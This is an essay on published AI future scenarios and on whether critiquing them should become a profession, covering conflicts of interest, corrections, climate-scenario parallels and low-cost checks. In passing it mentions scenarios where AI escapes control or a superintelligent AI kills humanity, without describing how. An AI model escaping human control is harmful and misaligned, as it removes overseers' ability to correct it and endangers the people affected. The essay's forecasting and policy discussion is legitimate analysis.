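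This describes a real danger, but one text per group can't show that any government chose differently because of it. The third text also fits the conclusion poorly, since Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves read it as treating AI as something communities can reshape or refuse. *Europe 2031* might be a better example of narrowing. In it, Europe either builds data centres quickly or becomes irrelevant, so a policy like Uuk's, which would do neither, hardly comes up.

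### What a report can't do

The first argument for concrete stories is that they reach a wider audience. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) noted that technologists and economists had been discussing AI's economic risks for some time, but that these discussions were now getting wider attention. Maximilian Negele, a co-author of *Europe 2031*, described an "incredible translation barrier" between Brussels and San Francisco. His colleague Judith Dada wrote, in Dadalogue's *Europe 2031*, that Europeans talk about AI constantly but have barely begun to think concretely about what it means for them. A story about a character who fails at her job may make those consequences clear to an official who wouldn't finish a technical report.

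A specific story is also easier to correct than a vague worry. Because Citrini's scenario describes each step, Albrecht could identify the one that ignores prices. An explicit economic model would have made correction easier still, and Smith complained that without one he had to guess why the scenario's economy crashes. Others have since made the story testable. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes a prediction market that pays out if at least three of five conditions hold before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10 per cent and a fall of more than 30 per cent in the S&P 500.

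Pearl accepts that such stories can clear away "mental fog". Treating every story as a lie, as he recommends, would lose that benefit. It would also be hard to do with *AI 2027*, because many of its dated predictions came close to being right.

### Checks for a reader or editor

A useful first question is who gains if people believe the scenario. Investors helped write *Europe 2031*, and its plan would send a great deal of money into AI infrastructure. This doesn't make the plan wrong, but an editor should ask whether any of them would profit from it. The same question applies to critics, including a trading firm that tells investors not to panic.

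Financial holdings matter most when a scenario names real companies. Somebody who had bet $1 million against American Express would have made about $72,000 on the day its shares fell 7.2 per cent, whether or not the crisis of 2028 happens. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* that James van Geelen, the founder of Citrini Research, says his portfolio has gained more than 200 per cent since May 2023. Shah is also an investor. Readers of a story like theirs need to know what the writers own and whether they plan to trade, though these facts are not evidence of misconduct.

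An unrelated case shows why the second part matters. In a complaint against Andrew Left of Citron Research, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) alleged that he recommended trades to his readers, then quickly reversed his own positions once prices had moved by an average of more than 12 per cent. Left pleaded not guilty to related criminal charges. BNN Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Case Spooks Short Sellers to Add Research Warnings* (2024) reports that another firm afterwards told its readers to assume it would close much of its position very soon after publishing. Scenario authors could say the same in one line at the top, or promise not to trade for a month.

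An editor should then check which claims the fiction label covers. *Europe 2031* calls itself "disciplined imagination, not a prediction", yet its introduction says flatly that without drastic change "Europe will lose the ability to shape its own future". The label covers Caroline and the plot, but readers also need to know how confident the authors are in that sentence. Citrini's essay opens with a clear disclaimer, then mixes invented headlines credited to Bloomberg and Reuters with real facts, such as the $10.2 billion buyout of the software company Zendesk in 2022. Someone who sees only a screenshot could mistake the inventions for facts. Marking each invented headline as fictional would prevent this. Using invented companies, as *AI 2027* does with OpenBrain, would also prevent it, but makes a scenario harder to grade later.

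Corrections are the hardest part because they have to reach the people who saw the original. John Loeber's rebuttal of Citrini got more than a million views on X. He posted it in the early hours of Monday, before the New York market opened, but the shares still fell. Qualifications also get lost over time. More than a year after *AI 2027* came out with two endings, Pearl summarised it as a story in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity. An editor can put corrections at the top of the original page, send them to everyone who received the scenario, and ask a dozen readers a few weeks later what they think the scenario predicts.

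## Whether a field of scenario critique is forming, and whether it should

Although anyone can check a scenario in these ways, few people do it as their job. Titotal audited the *AI 2027* timeline model in his spare time. If he hadn't, the bug that made AI speed up research too early might have gone unnoticed.

In an established field, such checks don't depend on someone volunteering. The field has recognised methods, people paid to use them, places to publish, shared standards, training for newcomers and records of who turned out to be right. As of late 2026, people who write AI scenarios have the beginnings of most of these, while people who criticise the scenarios have much less.

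### Scenario writing is becoming organised

Convergence Analysis began as a research collaboration in 2017 and became an institute with a team of ten in March 2024. In its launch announcement, *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) complained of a "serious dearth" of research into how likely different AI scenarios were and what would cause them. Through a new scenario research programme, the institute planned to collect existing scenarios, generate more by combining their main uncertainties, and test policies against all of them.

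Convergence Analysis also founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group. Researchers from civil society organisations met there regularly to criticise each other's scenarios, according to the Centre for Future Generations, whose staff took part. The network is the closest thing in this area to routine peer review. But it works in private, so readers of a finished scenario can't see which objections came up or how the writers dealt with them.

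The methods for building scenarios have names and a small literature. Convergence Analysis reviewed several of them and found that they are simple to use with one or two uncertainties but get harder as the combinations multiply. Hua and Belfield had 486 possible futures in their study of European competition law, so they tested the law against one uncertainty at a time. This can miss effects that appear only when uncertainties combine. For example, early AGI might be bad if alignment is hard but good if it is easy. Kilian and colleagues had more than 15 million combinations and used an expert survey and software to reduce them to four.

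Universities are also using scenarios more. For *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched ten years of papers in the main digital library for computer science and found 59 that used scenarios to explore the effects of a new technology. About two a year appeared until 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Twenty of the 21 papers mainly about AI appeared in 2022 or later.

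But these researchers don't form a single field. They use six names for the method, so someone who searches for "speculative design" may miss the work on "scenario building". Most of them also have a different aim from Kokotajlo or his critics. In 22 of the papers, researchers used scenarios to learn what people need or value, such as how older adults want a voice assistant to talk about health. In only ten did they mainly try to anticipate threats. The review is good evidence that scenario writing is spreading, but it offers little evidence that more people are testing scenarios that others have published.

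Newcomers can now get training through MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, which ran a ten-week programme that ended on 4 December 2026. Fellows received $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, according to MATS (2026). MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* page lists scenarios, policy memos and forecasting reports among the things a fellow might produce.

One group of mentors comes from the AI Futures Project, which offers fellows at least two hours of individual meetings a week. The project suggests that fellows write scenarios that branch off *AI 2027* or *AI 2040*, or that explore other worlds. Writing a branch is a good way to find a weak point in the original. But the mentors, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, produced *AI 2040*, so a fellow who wanted to show that it rests on a mistake would be working under them.

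### Critics are mostly volunteers

The AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny "so rare in AI policy", using the term in the narrow sense of scrutinising policies. Criticism of published scenarios is more common, but much of it concerns that organisation's own work. Marcus, titotal, Buterin, Davidson, 1a3orn and Ngo all wrote about *AI 2027* or *AI 2040* on blogs or in newsletters.

Ngo is the clearest example of someone paid to criticise a scenario. He worked part-time as a consultant to the AI Futures Project for about a year, mostly criticising drafts of *AI 2040* and suggesting improvements. The team acted on some of his points but not others. It then asked him to write up his remaining objections for publication alongside the scenario, and didn't review what he wrote. He told readers not to treat him as fully unbiased, since the project had paid him to develop the criticism.

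This arrangement worked better than one might expect. Ngo criticised the scenario's format, its focus on China and its assumption of a sharp takeoff, which covers most of its main argument. A day after the launch, Larsen invited others to write a scenario closer to Ngo's view. But the authors chose their own critic, and readers can't see those of Ngo's objections that the team accepted before publication. The project also paid titotal and Johnson, and it offers the prizes for errors and for rival scenarios. As a result, much of the known funding for criticism of these scenarios comes from their authors.

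There appears to be no journal for critiques of AI scenarios. Barnett and colleagues mention older journals, such as *Futures* and the *Journal of Forecasting*, that could publish them. But bloggers have good reasons to keep publishing on blogs. Kokotajlo answered Buterin within a day, faster than any journal could publish a reply.

Critics of AI scenarios have no common standard. Scenario planners broadly agree on what makes a good scenario, but their criteria don't help anyone check a model or grade a prediction. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists four requirements: a scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision, and challenging to its readers' expectations. A set of scenarios should also differ in structure instead of being variations on one story. "Plausible" here means only that the events could happen, so *AI 2027* could meet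 all four requirements and still be extremely unlikely.

Sarma and colleagues found similar gaps when they reviewed AGI forecasting for RAND in April 2026. Influential models usually come from one person or a small team, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find errors in the code. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI forecasting may be "pre-paradigmatic", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a stage at which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence or which questions to ask.

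Their report isn't a systematic review. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers then checked and revised it. But what is publicly known about *AI 2027* supports their description. Titotal and Kwa each did careful work on one organisation's models, and nobody had assigned either of them to do it or to check the next model.

### What professional critics could add

No single critic has all the skills needed to test a scenario like *AI 2040*, which include running the code, knowing how Chinese officials think about inspections, and working out where the money goes when wages fall. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers usually lack training in forecasting, that the best forecasters usually lack technical knowledge, and that nobody knows which matters more for predicting AGI. They would like to bring in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.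 A permanent team could combine such people, whereas volunteers tend to check what they already understand.

Professionals could also make forecasts comparable. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds almost the same, was 69 years later, in 2116. Scenario writers add their own milestones, such as the superhuman coder and the automated coder, and readers rarely have time to work out how these relate. Sarma and colleagues propose a public document that lists the assumptions of all the leading models side by side, which would show whether two forecasters expect different things to happen or only define a milestone differently.

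A third benefit is independence from the AI companies. OpenAI paid for the development of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI may have earned the score honestly, but outsiders had less reason to trust it. They would also have less reason to trust a critic whose salary came from a company in the scenario.

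Finally, a profession could keep records of critics' accuracy. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament whose organisers tracked every participant's accuracy and identified people and methods that did substantially better than the rest. Nobody can yet score predictions about AGI itself this way, but critics also make claims that can be checked within a year or two, and readers have no convenient way to find out whose objections proved right.

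### How climate researchers share scenarios

Climate researchers run different models on a common set of emissions scenarios. The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project coordinates these scenarios for the models behind the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations climate science panel, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. When models given the same emissions predict different amounts of warming, researchers know the difference comes from the models. They can't compare AI scenarios this way, because each team chooses its own starting assumptions as well as its own model.

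The same system also produced a long dispute about how to label RCP8.5, the highest-emissions scenario of its generation. Its designers included it so that the set would span a wide range, according to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists. Yet scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual", as a briefing by the Canadian research centre PCIC (2021) notes. The title of *AI 2027* caused similar confusion.

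In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was misleading. According to Scientific American, one of their concerns was that an unreasonably high scenario could make targets such as those of the Paris Agreement look harder to reach than they are. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) disagreed in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, whose full title calls RCP8.5 "neither problematic nor misleading". The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase but didn't think this would change much of substance.

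The project largely did what the critics wanted in April 2026, when it published its next set of scenarios. According to Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, its researchers wrote that the emissions in the highest existing scenario had "become implausible" and cited Hausfather and Peters's article. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives three reasons for lowering the top of the range: emissions have followed a middle path, renewable energy has grown much faster than expected as its costs fell, and governments have adopted some climate policies. The last reason suggests the scenario may have become implausible partly because people took the danger seriously.

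This is a good argument for having an institution. An objection published in 2020 stayed on the record, and the people responsible for the next version had to consider it. But that took six years, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues added a correction to the title of *AI 2027* in less than eight months.

Changes to official scenarios also attract political attention. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports that President Trump greeted the news with "GOOD RIDDANCE". RealClimate replied that the update was routine and had been expected for years, and Utrecht University warned that more than 4°C of warming was still possible even with the lower emissions. If an official body retired a scenario in which AI escapes control, some politicians would probably conclude that the danger had passed, however carefully the body explained the decision.

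Sharing scenarios can also spread mistakes. Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic of the retired scenarios, says in *The Retreat Continues* that much of climate research, assessment and policy had relied on them for 15 years. Researchers who used RCP8.5 only to study extreme warming did nothing wrong, but when hundreds of studies start from the same assumption, a mistake in it affects all of them. AI forecasters would do better to share definitions and publish their assumptions in a common format than to agree on one set of futures.

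### Whether any of this improves decisions

The AI Futures Project defends its method by pointing to the American military, which games out a war over Taiwan in great detail, and to intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic planners. These examples show that serious organisations think scenarios are worth paying for, but not that they make better decisions as a result.

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether scenarios improve decisions, even though the method dates from the 1950s. Planners use scenarios partly to overcome tunnel vision and anchoring, but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that this works as "mixed". Barnett and colleagues sorted their 59 papers by purpose and by how much say participants had, but this doesn't show whether anyone made better decisions. Shell's scenarios are the method's most famous success, yet they led no more than a third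 of the company's critical decision centres to act.

It is easier to test whether a set of scenarios includes what later happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues did this with a program that generates scenarios. They gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and let it explore every story of up to five events that its rules allowed. Across its scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three pairs did go to war over the next five years, and all three were among those five.

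Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time:

(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (15 × 14 × 13) = 60 ÷ 2,730 ≈ 0.022

The result is impressive, but less so than it looks from the figure, because the researchers built the program after the wars had begun and what they knew may have influenced them. In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. A fairer test would be to publish a set of scenarios now and check it in 2031. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a government with the set would have prepared any better.

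Military wargaming is harder still to evaluate, because nobody can fight the same war both with and without the game. Sarma and colleagues say that red-teaming, in which people attack a plan as an opponent would, has proved valuable in intelligence analysis, but they give no figures. An organisation can also waste red-teaming, as the American military did in a well-known case, a large 2002 exercise called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired general, commanded the enemy and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest.

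For a critic, control over publication may matter more than professional standing. Van Riper had the standing, staff and budget that AI critics lack, but the organisers could still overrule him. Ngo, with far fewer resources, published his objections himself on launch day, without his employers reviewing them.

Criticism has at least improved the scenarios. After titotal's audit, the AI Futures Project corrected its model and moved a published forecast by more than two years. Davidson's objection led Larsen to propose a different version of Plan A. An experiment could test whether criticism also helps readers. Researchers could give 200 officials the same scenario, add a critique for half of them, and ask everyone to forecast a dozen events due within a year. If the officials who had read the critique forecast no more accurately than the others, the case for paying critics would be much weaker.

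### How a profession could do harm

Giving critics a professional title would make scenarios and critiques more persuasive without necessarily making them more accurate. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Readers already find detailed stories too convincing. If a certified critic had approved *AI 2027*, some readers would have taken that as a reason to believe its date.

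Professionals might not settle the big disagreements either. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of human extinction for months, with incentives to persuade each other. The two groups' estimates of the risk from AI still didn't converge. A professional body that published one official view would therefore probably be hiding a disagreement. Sarma and colleagues would prefer a clear account of whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

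The people involved already know one another. Kokotajlo helped write both scenarios, reviewed the Centre for Future Generations' drafts, commented on the RAND report and now mentors fellows. He is an obvious person to ask, and RAND also consulted Narayanan, who disagrees with him about a lot. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake. If these people also set the entry requirements for a profession, they might admit mainly people who think like them.

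Avin (2024) suggests that group methods can correct some of the biases of individual researchers, and computer scientists have some experience of including outsiders. In 12 of the papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, researchers used scenarios to help marginalised groups imagine the technology they wanted. One team took walks with an Indigenous community in Namibia and Angola to discuss green energy. Most commonly, though, participants only commented on scenarios. Experts alone had written those scenarios in 19 of 21 papers, and including more people achieves little if experts still choose the story.

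Funders could also shape criticism without editing it, by choosing which scenarios get the most scrutiny. A foundation that worries about extinction might hire people to examine optimistic scenarios more closely than frightening ones, and an AI company might do the opposite. Government funding would put different pressures on critics, particularly if the scenario concerned a government's failures.

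The most serious harm from making scenario critique a profession might be losing critics like titotal and 1a3orn. Both write under pseudonyms, and no employer or professional body decides what they may say. Titotal could call the timeline model bad without worrying about his next grant, and could decline to offer an alternative. They could still blog, but authors might start to ignore critics outside the profession. Standards could also be set too early. If forecasters still disagree about what counts as evidence, a rulebook written in 2027 could lock in the methods that were popular that year.

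### Steps short of a profession

These are arguments against licences, official scenarios and a single governing body, but not against paying people to check scenarios, which is the main shortage at present. Four smaller steps could provide most of the benefits, and versions of all four already exist.

Commissioned criticism is the easiest to copy. Any organisation that publishes a scenario could hire a critic who disagrees with its basic assumptions, fix the fee in advance and let the critic publish the same day without prior review. It should also list the objections it accepted before publication. Readers of *AI 2040* never got such a list from Ngo's work. Ideally, somebody other than the authors would choose the critic. A foundation could fund this and assign critics to the most widely read scenarios, including those, like Citrini's, whose authors never asked for a review.

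Ten weeks of this work would cost about $11,500 in stipend at the MATS rate, plus living costs. The stipend is 23 times what titotal received for his corrections, but it is very little to spend on checking a document that a vice president might read.

Assumption registers would take even less work, because authors already have most of the information. The Centre for Future Generations published definitions for all 25 uncertainties it considered and its reasons for leaving out 16. If other teams used the same columns, someone could merge their registers into the comparison that Sarma and colleagues want. The Centre presents its process as a record of what it did rather than a method for everyone to follow, and teams that shared a format could still choose their own assumptions.

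Independent grading needs slightly more care. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions honestly, but readers shouldn't have to rely on that. Two outsiders could grade the same claims separately and report how often they agreed. Simple agreement can be misleading when most claims are easy, as in this invented example with 50 claims:

| | Grader B: came true | Grader B: did not |
|---|---|---|
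| Grader A: came true | 36 | 4 |
| Grader A: did not | 4 | 6 |

The graders agree on 42 of the 50 claims, or 84 per cent. But each of them marked 80 per cent of the claims as true, so they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent even if they had assigned their marks at random. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

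(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The graders in this example differ over which claims failed, and agree on only six of the 14 that at least one of them marked wrong. Barnett and colleagues used the same statistic when choosing papers for their review. Two of them screened papers in batches until they reached 0.94, and only after that one person continued alone. Graders of a scenario could do the same, and a low score would show that the claims were too vague to grade.

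Prizes work best for jobs with a clear result, such as finding a bug. They are less suited to rival scenarios, which can take months to write with no guarantee of payment. The AI Futures Project's $2,500 would pay for only about two weeks of work at the MATS rate. A funder who wanted rivals to *AI 2040* could pay several teams a small sum for an outline, then give the best two enough to finish. An outside panel should choose the two, so that no team has to win over the people it is arguing against.

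If funders try these steps and critics still can't keep up with the scenarios worth checking, that would be a good reason to create permanent jobs. The jobs should be spread across several institutions with different funders, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, so that no single funder could end the work by losing interest.
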